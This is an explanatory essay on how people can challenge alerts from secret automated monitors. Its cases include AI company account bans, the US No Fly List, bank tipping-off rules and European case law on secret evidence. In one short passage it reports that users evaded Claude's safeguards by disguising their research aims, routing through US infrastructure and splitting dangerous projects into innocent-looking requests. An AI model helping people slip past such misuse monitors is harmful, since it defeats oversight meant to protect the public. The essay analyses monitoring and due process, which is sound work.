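# Challenging Alerts from Automated Monitors Whose Methods Are Secret

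## What an alert is and what it takes to challenge one

Automated monitors check the conduct of people, accounts and software, and issue alerts when some of it looks suspect. Banks use them on card payments, governments on passenger lists, and AI companies on the requests customers send to their models. An alert can lead an organisation to block a payment, keep a passenger off a flight or close an account. Anyone who wants to challenge an alert needs to know something about it, but the organisation that runs the monitor may have good reason to keep its methods, its sources or the monitoring itself secret. Courts have long faced this conflict in cases that depend on secret evidence, and AI companies now face it when they suspend accounts.

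On 23 October 2026 OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who publishes as log4j. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), OpenAI's email cited only a breach of its terms and usage policies concerning "Cyber Abuse", without naming a particular activity, and included a button for appeals. About two days earlier, log4j had posted a series of messages about gaining full control of a Samsung television that the researcher owned. log4j denied ever using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and described the work as reverse engineering (taking compiled software apart to learn how it works) on a local machine. The researcher put the loss at about $500. All of this is log4j's own account, which nobody has independently confirmed.

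Other people guessed at the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* linked the ban to the television and reported log4j's suspicion that a primitive classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, was to blame. But CafeF pointed out that log4j's post about the ban did not mention the television. OpenAI had not confirmed which activity set off the alert.

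To answer properly, log4j would need to know which sessions or files OpenAI had in mind and whether OpenAI was sure that log4j was the one using the account. It would also help to know what OpenAI concluded from the activity, which clause of the policy forbids it, and why the penalty was a ban and not a warning. An appellant who has only the label can do little more than give a general assurance of good faith and guess at the cause, and a wrong guess may disclose conduct that the monitor never detected.

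From here on, a monitor is an automated system that watches conduct and marks some of it as suspect, and its operator is the organisation that runs it. The mark is an alert, or flag. The flagged party is the person, organisation or AI system that the alert concerns. AI systems are included because companies now deploy and monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. One example is Codex, the OpenAI coding agent that log4j reportedly used. An overseer is a person or body responsible for a monitored AI system, such as its user, deployer, developer or an outside investigator. If a monitor had stopped Codex halfway through a task, Codex would have been the flagged party and log4j one of its overseers. A challenge is a request to withdraw an alert, or its consequence, because it is wrong or unjustified.

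### What a challenge can attack

A challenge can dispute the identity of the flagged party, the facts on record, the inference the operator drew from them, the rule it applied, or the consequence it imposed. Each requires different evidence, and secrecy obstructs some far more than others.

Identity is often the easiest to settle. In November 2026 Google admitted that it had suspended a developer's account by mistake. According to its statement in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, automated systems look for unusual signals that someone has hijacked or is abusing an account. Owners can normally clear such an alert with a code that Google sends to their phone. The code is evidence that the rightful owner is present, and Google reveals nothing about the signals.

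A dispute over facts concerns which commands ran, on which files, and when. log4j claims to have worked only with various executable files, and OpenAI's logs might support that, but log4j cannot check the claim against the logs until OpenAI says which entries it relied on. The records also have to exist. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argued that a later review needs the inputs to the decision, the relevant state of the world at the time, and the version of the algorithm then in use, because a system that learns may have changed by the time anyone appeals. They conceded that keeping records on this scale can conflict with privacy and data protection.

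An alert can be based on accurate facts but a wrong inference. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a cybersecurity recruiter reported losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security jobs. If the account is accurate, the résumés did contain text about attacking computers, and the mistake was treating that text as a sign of an attack. Sometimes the operator itself doubts the inference. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could not tell whether several biologists meant harm, but closed their accounts because they had done sensitive research and tried to conceal it.

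Other disputes are about what the rule covers. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, xiehysh (2026) told OpenAI that a development team had scanned its own app and servers for weaknesses, and asked in effect whether that counts as abuse. log4j's case raised the same uncertainty. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for vetted cyber defenders, and on 24 October a user asked the company to state whether people may analyse and take over their own devices with ordinary access or must join Daybreak first. The type of access matters in practice. CafeF reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the specialised model in Daybreak's upper tier completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) reports that two days after the user's question, an OpenAI engineer, Tarun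 Gogineni, wrote on X that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex" and that the blocks were mostly accidental. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, Gogineni also thinks nobody should lose an account merely for reverse-engineering a device.

A flagged party can also accept everything else about an alert and object only to its consequence. Users of Google's AI coding tool Antigravity feared that one violation would make them lose decades of email and photographs along with the tool. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that Google revised the tool's terms so that a violation in Antigravity leads only to the loss of Antigravity. The change made every future wrong alert less harmful without Google having to disclose how the monitor works.

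### What an operator may want to hide

An operator may want to hide that monitoring happens at all, because people who learn of it can stop what they are doing, destroy evidence or move to an unmonitored channel. This reason is strongest during an investigation. It is much weaker once the operator has acted, because a researcher who can no longer log in already knows that something flagged the account.

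Secrecy about how the monitor works has a different purpose, to prevent evasion. Tom's Guide reports that the biologists whom Anthropic blocked had disguised the aim of their work to avoid setting off Claude's safeguards, and that one had reached Claude from an unsupported region through virtual infrastructure in the United States. A user can also split a dangerous project into dozens of requests that each look innocent. A list of the monitor's signals and thresholds would make evasion easier for such people.

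Disclosing the basis for an alert can also expose whoever supplied the information. An informant may face retaliation, and a partner that shared a tip in confidence may stop sharing if the tip appears in someone's appeal. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it gave authorities and industry partners intelligence from the operations it disrupted, where appropriate. When companies exchange material this way, an alert at one company can be based on something another observed.

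These reasons are legitimate, but they don't justify withholding as much as operators usually do. Operators should still disclose which rule the flagged party broke, since people can only follow a rule they know. In log4j's case, an employee publicly stated OpenAI's position on reverse engineering three days after the ban. Operators probably leave some alerts unexplained because individual explanations take more staff time than a standard label.

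### How often alerts are wrong

A false positive is an alert on innocent conduct. Google wrote in its November statement, "False positives are rare." That can be true of all accounts but badly misleading about the flagged ones, among which false positives can be common, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its monitor catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

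| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All accounts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are right is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%. Only one innocent user in a hundred is flagged, but about eleven of every twelve alerts fall on innocent users. The cause is the low base rate, the proportion of abusive accounts in the whole population. Innocent accounts outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces more alerts than all the real abuse does.

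Catching more abusers barely increases the share of alerts that are correct. If a monitor caught every abuser but still wrongly flagged 1% of innocent accounts, about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting that error rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to about 47%. For nine alerts in ten to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,000.

An average error rate also doesn't show which groups are wrongly flagged most often. If 5,000 of the innocent accounts belonged to security professionals, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of them, they would account for 1,000 of the 9,990 wrong alerts. The overall error rate would still be 1%, but the rate for security professionals would be 20%. A disparity like this is plausible because hobby reverse engineering and criminal cracking can be hard to distinguish automatically.

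The calculation shows that a reviewer who treats an alert as strong proof of guilt may be badly wrong, even if the monitor is unlikely to flag any given innocent account. It doesn't show that most appeals have merit, since the 900 abusers can appeal too. Many operators also run a further check before imposing a penalty, which should raise the share of penalties that are deserved. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the companies can replace them with real ones. OpenAI has published no figures on suspensions like log4j's.

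### The order of a challenge

A challenge involves notice, reasons, a reply, a decision and a remedy. Notice means telling the flagged party about the alert or a measure based on it. From the reasons, the party learns what it has to answer. If secrecy prevents the operator from giving full reasons, it may be able to give a gist, which is a summary of the allegations specific enough to answer but without secret sources and methods. The party then replies, and someone decides whether the alert stands, usually through the company's own appeals process if the alert led to an account ban. If the challenge succeeds, a remedy has to undo the harm. For log4j, that would mean restoring the account and the lost $500, and presumably also clearing the record so that the flag doesn't count against the researcher next time.

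A failure early in this sequence undermines the later steps. log4j received notice and a way to reply, but only two words of explanation in between. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, of similar failures by American state governments that used algorithms to make decisions. Some gave no notice of their decisions, some explained them inadequately, and some told people too little about how to appeal.

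When Lyons and her co-authors wrote their paper, ethics guidelines had begun to include "contestability", the ability to contest algorithmic decisions, but gave little guidance on what it required. Australia's government had proposed it in 2019 as one of eight principles for AI and invited comment. The researchers read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that discussed contesting decisions or obtaining redress. The respondents disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it exists to protect individuals, and they expected much the same processes as for contesting human decisions. Most submissions came from universities and companies, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the study offers little evidence of what people subject to such decisions want.

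Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already contained a right of this kind. When it allows a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the basis of consent or a contract, the person affected may obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Official guidance suggests that the organisation that made the decision should review it internally, but Lyons and colleagues found nothing specifying how. They quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who doubted whether a company whose interests differ from its users' would provide adequate process and fair results. Secrecy adds to that doubt, because the company then also controls what the user may know.

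### Past decisions and future ones

Getting a wrong decision reversed and getting a better one next time are different goals, though flagged parties often have both. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a post on the same OpenAI forum, rfrisch described testing clients' systems with permission for twelve years and receiving two warnings for cyber abuse. OpenAI lifted the first after rfrisch explained the work, but upheld the second. Without knowing what had triggered the second warning, rfrisch asked OpenAI to lift it too, then asked how to avoid another.

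The request to lift the warning concerns a past decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that contesting a decision means establishing whether the operator followed the relevant rules in that case, which an explanation of the algorithm does not settle by itself. Their example is the German competition authority's inquiry into Lufthansa, whose automated pricing had raised fares by up to 30% after a rival went bankrupt. Lufthansa cleared itself by showing that the cheaper fare classes were booked up and that the price range for each class was comparable to earlier years. Both points were about what the system had done with fares and seats, so neither depended on how it worked internally.

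How to avoid another warning is a question about the future, and computer scientists have studied it under the name "recourse". Ustun and colleagues, whose work Lyons and colleagues discuss, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs within that person's control. Ustun and colleagues built a tool that lists such changes. Each entry amounts to a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change in the input would have changed the monitor's output. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano objected that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the original decision was correct. rfrisch could use such a list to see what to do differently, but is complaining that no change was needed.

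A list of changes that would prevent an alert would help people evade a secret monitor. The operator therefore has a stronger case for withholding that list than for withholding an account of what the flagged party did on a given day. The operator can sometimes help honest users avoid alerts without giving them the list. Since February 2026 OpenAI has run a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, under which verified defenders meet fewer refusals when they analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. Such verification might spare rfrisch a third warning without revealing anything about the classifier, but it would not overturn the second.

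## Finding out that an alert exists

log4j and rfrisch knew that OpenAI had flagged them because OpenAI wrote to tell them. Without notice, a flagged party can't ask for reasons, correct the facts or press an appeal button. It also has no cause to keep the records that might later clear it. By the time it finds out, messages may be gone and witnesses may have forgotten.

Operators handle notice of an alert in four ways. With full notice, the flagged party learns that an alert exists and what measure followed from it. Most account bans come close to this. With notice of the consequence only, the party experiences the measure, such as a refusal at the boarding gate, but nobody will confirm that an alert led to it. With delayed notice, the operator tells the party only after an inquiry. With no notice, nobody ever tells the party anything.

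### The No Fly List before 2015

For the No Fly List, a court forced the US government to move from notice of the consequence only to nearly full notice. The list names people whom airlines may not carry to, from, within or over the United States. Officials decide whom to list, and the alert comes when a passenger's name matches an entry. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented several people on the list, reported the government's count for June 2016 as about 81,000 people, about 1,000 of them US citizens or legal residents (ACLU 2019).

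A screening centre under the FBI maintains a terrorist watchlist, and the No Fly List is a small part of it. To put someone on the watchlist, the centre needs reasonable suspicion that the person is a known or suspected terrorist. For the No Fly List, the person must also pose one of four specific threats, such as an attack on an aircraft.

Before 2015, a traveller an airline had turned away could complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. Officials checked whether the traveller was on the No Fly List and belonged there, then wrote to say that they had finished their review. They did not say whether the traveller was on the list, and they gave no assurance about future flights.

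Under such a policy, everyone gets the same letter because if officials told unlisted people that they were clear, anyone not told this could conclude that they were listed. In her dissent in *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Judge Pillard cites a 2020 government document reporting that about 98% of complaints turn out to have no connection with anyone on the watchlist. If the share was similar before 2015, officials could have told nearly everyone who received the standard letter that they were not on the watchlist.

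*Latif v. Holder* (2014), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, includes the accounts of thirteen US citizens who sued over the policy. The government did not contest these accounts for the purposes of the ruling. Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran living in Egypt, could not board a flight from Cairo to Madrid in April 2010. Stuck abroad, he missed the evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefit, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, lost a job offer because he could not fly home from Colombia for a medical examination. He eventually got home after a twelve-day journey, during which the authorities of several countries detained and questioned him.

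FBI agents, other officials or airline staff had told some of the plaintiffs, including Latif, that they were on the list, but the government would not confirm it in writing. Going to court under the old rules would not have helped, because the government gave its file to the judges without telling travellers even whether they were listed. Travellers therefore couldn't knowingly correct anything in the file.

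On 24 June 2014 the court ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that the procedure violated the constitutional right to due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. According to the ACLU, the court called the procedure "wholly ineffective" and required the government to confirm listings, give reasons and allow a meaningful challenge. The government then told seven of the ACLU's original clients that they could fly, about four years after the suit began.

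### The 2015 procedure and the balancing test

Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who complain to the redress programme have received a letter stating whether they are on the No Fly List. Those on the list can request more information. Officials respond with a second letter that identifies which of the four criteria applies and, where they consider it safe, includes an unclassified summary of the evidence. The traveller can reply with arguments and documents. The screening centre reviews the reply and either removes the name or recommends keeping it. The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issues the final order, which a federal appeals court can review.

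The procedure starts only when a traveller complains, so a listed person who hasn't tried to fly hears nothing. It also doesn't formally tell travellers whether they are on the wider watchlist. HSToday's *GAO*, an article on work by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that, according to the FBI, the government still generally neither confirms nor denies whether someone is on the watchlist. Americans on it therefore typically don't know they are.

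Four of the plaintiffs stayed on the No Fly List and challenged the new procedure too. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the balancing test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court using this test weighs the private interest at stake against the government's interest, which includes the cost of any extra procedure. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much that risk would probably fall with additional safeguards.

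The judges found the travellers' interest substantial, since flying is often the only practical way to cover great distances. They gave the highest rank to the government's interests in combating terrorism and keeping intelligence secret. Most of the dispute was about the risk of error. Two experts for the plaintiffs said they knew of no method that reliably predicts terrorism. The plaintiffs also pointed out that a reasonable suspicion standard allows officials to list a person they think is probably harmless. They asked for a standard of clear and convincing evidence, all the reasons for their listing, the original evidence and a live hearing.

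The court kept the lower standard, reasoning that Congress had told the TSA to stop passengers who "may be" a threat and so had decided who should bear the risk of mistakes. But it held that listed travellers are presumptively entitled to full reasons and the evidence, except for classified material that officials cannot safely disclose even in summary. After reading the secret filings, it concluded that the four men had received enough information, or that any shortfall had not changed the outcome.

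The ACLU objected that the four men, none of them charged with a crime, had been unable to fly for more than nine years because of "vague criteria, secret evidence, and unreliable government predictions". It had wanted the full reasons and a neutral decision-maker. By then all four men knew they were on the list, so the ACLU was objecting to what happened after they were told. The objection is strongest for one plaintiff, whose letter mentioned only concerns about the nature and purpose of a trip to Yemen in 2010. To say that further disclosure would not have helped a traveller, judges have to estimate how useful his reply would have been if he had had the information to write it.

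### Saad bin Khalid's two cases

Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, went through the whole 2015 procedure. In 2019 he was unable to board a flight from Pakistan to the United States, and after he complained, officials confirmed that he was on the No Fly List. In January 2022 they sent him a summary that cited concerns about his association with a "known terrorist organization" and his candour when FBI agents interviewed him in 2012. Khalid answered through a lawyer that he had been a minor in 2012, had told the truth as far as he remembered and had no association with foreign terrorists. In June 2022 the head of the TSA kept him on the list.

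On 14 April 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided two cases that Khalid had brought. In one, published on FindLaw as *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, three judges read the secret part of the record and unanimously upheld the listing and the redress procedure. They followed an earlier ruling that the procedure is adequate, and noted that Khalid could still travel by other means. They also mentioned a man named Tarhuni, whom officials had told of concerns about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. Tarhuni replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government took him off the list, partly because of his submission. Khalid had no such place or dates to respond to, and could do little more than deny a connection to an unnamed organisation.

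*Khalid v. Blanche* concerned the wider watchlist. Khalid had to infer that he was on it from his place on the No Fly List, because everyone on that list is also on the watchlist. The judges held, by two votes to one, that he could not challenge his watchlist listing until he was off the No Fly List. A district court can normally order the screening centre to remove a name from the watchlist. But removing Khalid's name would also take him off the No Fly List and so undo the TSA's order, which only an appeals court may do.

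Judge Pillard, who wrote the ruling in the other case, dissented in this one. She argued that a district court would be setting aside the centre's decision rather than the TSA's, even if the TSA's order then had no further effect. She added that the TSA does not routinely see the centre's full file, so its order is no substitute for a review of the watchlist decision. The majority replied that the courts had only postponed review. Khalid can complain again after his next travel problem, and the centre regularly re-examines its listings.

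*D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on "no-fly" list* (2026), a post on Papers, Please!, a site that campaigns for freedom of travel, argued that the two rulings together denied Khalid "any meaningful review". That fits the watchlist case, where the judges never considered whether he belongs on the list. In the No Fly List case, judges did examine the evidence, though Khalid could not see all of it. Under these rulings, someone who is only on the watchlist, with no TSA order blocking the suit, can sue at once but will generally not know they are listed.

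### Banks that may not explain

The US government keeps No Fly listings secret by choice, but the law forbids banks from "tipping off" customers they report for suspected money laundering. In the United Kingdom, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for staff of banks and other regulated businesses to disclose that someone has filed a suspicious activity report, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The US Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it.

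The customer sees only the effects of an alert. A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before going ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does, the payment stays frozen for a further 31 days, which a court can extend. Throughout, the bank may be unable to tell the customer why the payment is frozen. In *Squirrell v. National Westminster Bank* (2005), a company went to the High Court because its bank had frozen its account and would not explain. The judge sympathised with the company but found that the bank had done exactly what the legislation required. After a freeze, the bank often closes the account and sends the customer a short letter saying that it no longer wishes to provide the account.

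Both bans are narrower than this silence suggests. The British offence requires that the disclosure be likely to harm an investigation. The US rules protect the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying transactions and documents. A US bank may therefore ask a customer about a series of cash deposits, as long as it doesn't reveal that it reported them. Banks have reason to say less than the law allows, because an employee who misjudges what is permitted can commit an offence, while a bank that stays silent usually loses only one customer.

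In the UK, for contracts made from 28 April 2026 onwards, payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account, along with a specific explanation and information on how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. There are exceptions for financial crime, and a bank need not give an explanation that would amount to tipping off. Under older contracts, the usual minimum is two months' notice, with no general duty to give reasons. The ombudsman can receive a bank's evidence in confidence, so a customer can have a closure reviewed independently even if the bank will not explain it.

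The United States has no comparable general rule at the federal level, and the account agreement largely determines how much warning a customer gets. An August 2025 executive order directed regulators to act against closures on political or religious grounds, but it did not give customers a right to know why a bank had closed their account.

### Delayed notice in Europe

Unlike a closed bank account, a tapped telephone gives its owner no sign that anything has happened, and European courts have had to decide what the owner can do. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a surveillance law without being able to show that anyone had used it against them. The European Court of Human Rights let them sue, because otherwise secrecy would have put the measure beyond challenge. It then upheld the law. German authorities had to tell people about surveillance once they could do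 so without endangering its purpose, and an independent commission could require them to. The court accepted that some people might never be told, since telling them even years later could reveal an intelligence service's methods or identify its agents.

Under the Russian law at issue in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), people were never told that the state had intercepted their communications. Roman Zakharov, a publisher's editor-in-chief, complained that mobile operators had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. Russian courts offered a remedy only to people who could prove interception, which hardly anyone could do without being notified. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private life. It said that a state must either tell people afterwards or let anyone who suspects surveillance bring a case without proving that it happened.

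The United Kingdom has taken the second course. Anyone can complain to its Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can demand the secret records and investigate for itself. If the complaint fails, the tribunal says only that it has made no determination in the complainant's favour, which can mean either that no surveillance took place or that it was lawful. The arrangement provides a check on the operator, but it helps only people who already suspect something, and they can contribute little to the investigation without knowing what happened.

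The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, went further in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). It ruled that authorities who obtain someone's stored telephone and internet records must tell that person as soon as notice can no longer jeopardise the investigation. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it applied the idea to software that scans everyone's traffic data for signs of terrorism. The authority must publish general information about the scanning but need not notify everyone whose data is scanned. If the software finds a match and officials identify the person to look more closely, they must notify that person once it is safe to do so.

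### When notice reveals the monitor

Operators often defend secrecy by arguing that notifying the flagged party would reveal the monitor. Whether this is true depends on what that party already knows. A traveller turned away by an airline knows that something stopped the journey, and can test this by booking another flight. A terrorist group could test each of its members the same way. Official confirmation adds some certainty and rules out mistaken identity, but it doesn't disclose sources or methods. The US government has confirmed No Fly listings since 2015, and it still kept the sensitive part of its record sealed in Khalid's case.

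Other consequences are easy to mistake for bad luck or to miss entirely. Khalid partly blames the watchlist for delays to the visa application he filed for his wife in 2019, but a slow application looks much the same whatever the cause. An extra search at the airport may be random. A wiretap has no visible effect, and people affected by someone else's AI agent may not know that the agent exists, let alone that a monitor flagged it. In these cases the flagged party does learn something new from notice, which can justify delaying it until an investigation is over. *Klass* allows notice to be withheld in some cases even after that, but in the German system the surveillance service did not make the final decision on whether an exception applied.

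When a bank closes an account without explanation, the customer doesn't know whether the bank has reported anything, since banks also close accounts for commercial reasons. The silence reveals more when the bank explains more of its other closures. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them after a suspicious activity report. If it explains none of the closures, a customer who hears nothing has a 10% chance of having been reported. Now suppose the bank has to give reasons wherever it lawfully can, and does so for 850 of the other 900. Then 150 customers hear nothing, and 100 of them, or about 67%, have been reported.

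The new British rules probably make silence somewhat more suspicious, both for guilty customers and for innocent ones who still get no explanation, but most people who lose an account now find out why. The old No Fly letters protected the secret better, but only because officials also refused to reassure travellers who had never been on the list.

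## What reasons can be given without revealing the method

A flagged party that knows about an alert still needs reasons it can answer, but an operator protecting a secret method will want to give as few as possible. European courts have had to decide how much an accused person must be told, mostly in terrorism cases that depended on secret sources. They distinguish an allegation from the evidence for it. If the allegation is specific, the accused person can often answer it without seeing the evidence or learning where it came from.

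### The least a person must know

Closed material is evidence that a court sees but the affected party does not. The High Court explained in *Al Libi v Home Office* (2026) that British courts can base a decision on such material when disclosure would harm national security or another important public interest. After the attacks of September 2001, the British government took powers to detain foreign nationals it suspected of terrorism, and much of its evidence against them was closed. In the closed hearings, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represented the detainee but could not normally speak to him after reading the material.

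Eleven men challenged their detention before the European Court of Human Rights in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The judges accepted that the threat from al-Qaeda was a public emergency and that the government had strong reasons to protect its sources. They still required the government to disclose as much as it could without endangering national security or other people. Where it withheld evidence, the procedure had to compensate so that each detainee could challenge the allegations effectively. A special advocate could help by testing the evidence and arguing for more disclosure, but could not do this usefully if the detainee knew too little to instruct the advocate.

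If the disclosed evidence made up most of the case against a detainee, the court saw no unfairness in keeping the rest secret. If nearly all the evidence was secret, the hearing could still be fair as long as the disclosed allegations were specific. The court gave the example of an allegation that several of the men had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. A man accused of this can show that he was somewhere else, or explain what he was doing there, without learning who reported seeing him. But a hearing was unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and the decision rested solely or decisively on secret evidence.

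Less than four months later the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this reasoning to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). Control orders restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, in extreme cases almost to the point of house arrest, and the government needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to impose one. The government told AF, one of three men who appealed, that he had links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Both sides agreed that the disclosed material did not justify suspicion, so the case against him rested on the closed material.

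Another of the three, AE, learned that he was accused of having "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and of taking part in terrorist training before he came to Britain. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought this too general for anyone to answer with more than a denial. The European court's example was also an accusation of terrorist training, but AE had no place or dates to compare with his own movements. Saad bin Khalid, whom US officials accused of association with an unnamed terrorist organisation, was in much the same position.

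The judges allowed all three appeals. They held that a person under a control order must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, however strong the secret evidence is. He has no right to the underlying evidence or the identity of its sources.

Under the ruling, the government must either disclose more or stop relying on the secret material. A judge can't force it to publish a secret, but will quash the order if the order can't stand without that material. This choice gives officials a reason to re-examine what they are hiding. Lord Phillips quoted Baroness Hale's remark in an earlier control order case that authorities in other countries had found, when pushed, that they could disclose more than they first thought.

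### When the secret evidence looks unanswerable

The government argued in *AF* that a court may ask what difference disclosure would make. A lower-court judge had been quite sure that AF could have no answer to one part of the closed case, and most of the Court of Appeal thought a hearing might be fair in such circumstances. Lord Justice Sedley disagreed, writing that "you can never know" what difference disclosure might have made. He wrote that it is "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side, and that most lawyers have seen an apparently solid witness collapse within ten minutes of well-informed questioning.

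Lord Phillips was less sceptical of judges. Because reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, he expected some closed evidence to be strong enough to justify it whatever the suspect said. But a low threshold also allows the government to suspect someone because it has misread facts that the person could explain. He did not want to rely on even an able judge to tell these cases apart. He also expected suspects, their families and their friends to resent a punishment that nobody would explain, and thought the public would trust the courts more if it could see justice being done.

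Lord Hoffmann joined the ruling "with very considerable regret". He thought the European court's decision was wrong, but a treaty bound the UK to accept it. He wrote that most lawyers have heard of a seemingly unanswerable case being answered, but also know how rare that is. He feared that the decision could destroy the system of control orders. He also thought that avoiding every possible injustice to a suspect could leave the public without adequate protection.

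The strength of Lord Hoffmann's argument depends on the kind of evidence. Someone recorded planning an attack probably can't explain the recording away. But an automated monitor usually flags conduct that could be innocent, and often only the flagged party knows the innocent explanation. If the recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account over candidates' résumés described the events accurately, one sentence of explanation would have cleared up the alert. Without it, a reviewer who saw only text about attacking computers could have been quite sure that the account was being misused.

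Lord Hope acknowledged that requiring a gist can force the government to choose between exposing an informant and giving up an allegation. This happens when the details of the allegation would identify its source, for example when only one informant knew the date of a meeting. If it happened in a significant number of cases, he wrote, people would have to accept that the system was unsustainable.

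### Where courts require less

Courts have not given this minimum to everyone who faces secret evidence. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer had lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin. He claimed discrimination, and the Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to enough detail about the allegations to instruct his lawyers. The UK Supreme Court removed that requirement by eight to one. The majority distinguished this employment dispute from cases about personal liberty, and gave great weight to protecting the vetting process. Lord Kerr dissented, arguing that a court breaches the right to a fair trial when it relies on information hidden from one party, and that only the clearest legislation could permit this.

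Some disputes fall outside the right to a fair hearing. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hard core public authority prerogatives and disclosure in national security cases* (2026) reports the case of a British woman who was in a camp in Syria with her children. The Foreign Secretary had refused them consular assistance. The High Court held that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing, does not cover requests for such assistance, so there was no right to a gist.

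The High Court set another limit in the case of Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who represents Hamas in its legal challenge to the British ban on it. In August 2025 police stopped him at the port of Holyhead under counter-terrorism powers, seized his work phone and copied its contents. According to Computer Weekly, counsel for the police accepted that representing Hamas would not have been a proper reason to stop him, but said there was a proper reason that she could not give in open court. The Law Gazette reports that Ansari's special advocate argued for disclosing some of the closed material and that the police opposed disclosure.

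On 4 March 2026 Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled that Ansari was not entitled to the minimum set in *AF*. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* explains that he followed a Supreme Court decision about search warrants. A search is a short intrusion and does not change anyone's legal position. If it leads to a prosecution, the suspect has all the protections of a criminal trial. The judge thought the same was true of copying a phone, even one that might contain confidential legal material, because separate safeguards protected that material.

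Chamberlain also rejected an intermediate standard, as Tan (2026) discusses in *Policing Disclosure*. Some earlier judgments had suggested that the required disclosure might increase gradually with the seriousness of the measure. Chamberlain held that either the *AF* minimum applies in full, or the state need disclose only what would not damage national security. He saw no principled basis for anything in between, and thought it would make the law unworkably uncertain. On 7 April he refused permission to appeal. The campaign group CAGE reports in *Fahad Ansari goes to Court of Appeal after High Court rubber stamps* (2026) that Ansari was taking the case to the Court of Appeal.

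A yes-or-no rule is simpler than a sliding scale, but its result depends heavily on how a court classifies the measure. An account ban would be hard to classify because it doesn't restrict anyone's movements, but it is meant to last, unlike a search, and can deprive people of their work. All these rulings concern court hearings, not a company's internal appeals, so OpenAI can refuse log4j a gist without breaching any of them.

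### What a scanned air passenger may learn

In the cases above, people made the accusations, but *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns software that picks out air passengers. Under an EU directive, airlines send the booking records of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries to a national passenger information unit. The records include names, itineraries, contact and payment details, and baggage information.

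The unit's software compares the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and can also test them against "pre-determined criteria". According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), these are abstract profiles based on past and current investigations and on intelligence, used to find suspects the police don't yet know about. If a passenger matches, an official must review the result before the unit passes the data to the police or another authority.

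The court upheld the directive on 21 June 2022 but interpreted it strictly, partly because the software was often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six of its matches. The software had also identified passengers who did present a risk, so the court did not consider it useless, but held that its suitability depended essentially on the human review. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), a response from the digital rights network EDRi, criticised the judges for setting no standard of accuracy despite these figures.

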